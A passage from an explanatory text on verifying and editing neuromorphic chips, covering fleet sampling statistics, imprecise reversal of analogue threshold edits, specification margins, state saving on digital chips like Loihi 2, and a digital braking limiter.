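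Without an exact copy, engineers have to try risky edits on the device itself, and if it learns, the tests may change it. Even three thousand successful tests on one device may not show how other devices behave, so to learn about a whole fleet, engineers have to sample devices as well as scenes. If 59 randomly chosen devices all pass, they can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the fleet would pass.

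They can also no longer undo an edit exactly. Suppose an engineer changes the detector's threshold, then tries to set it back to 7 millivolts but can do so only to within 2 per cent. The window, originally 5.8 milliseconds, could then be anywhere from 4.8 to 6.7 milliseconds. An error like this in one neuron may be harmless, but undoing a large edit could leave thousands of such errors.

Proof can make up for some of this if the design has enough margin. Suppose the specification requires the detector to fire for any two pulses up to 4 milliseconds apart and never for a single pulse. Two pulses 4 milliseconds apart raise the voltage to 7.27 millivolts, and a single pulse raises it to 4. So every device with a threshold above 4 and no higher than 7.27 millivolts meets the specification. The devices can differ as long as the engineer has a reliable limit on how far the threshold can vary over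 a device's lifetime.

### Saving the state of a digital chip

Digital neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 avoid most of these problems because they store weights and voltages as numbers. Engineers can save the whole state of a network, load it onto a second chip and try an edit there. If the edit goes badly, they can restore the saved version exactly. To repeat a run exactly, they also need the same inputs and the saved state of any random-number generator the network uses. If the network is still learning, they need to save its state again shortly before each edit.

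A designer who needs an analogue network's low power consumption can still add a digital limiter, like the one that caps the car's speed. The limiter would keep the cart's braking force at or below 1.2 no matter how much the network drifts. But its only input is the braking force, so it could not stop the cart from braking at shadows.
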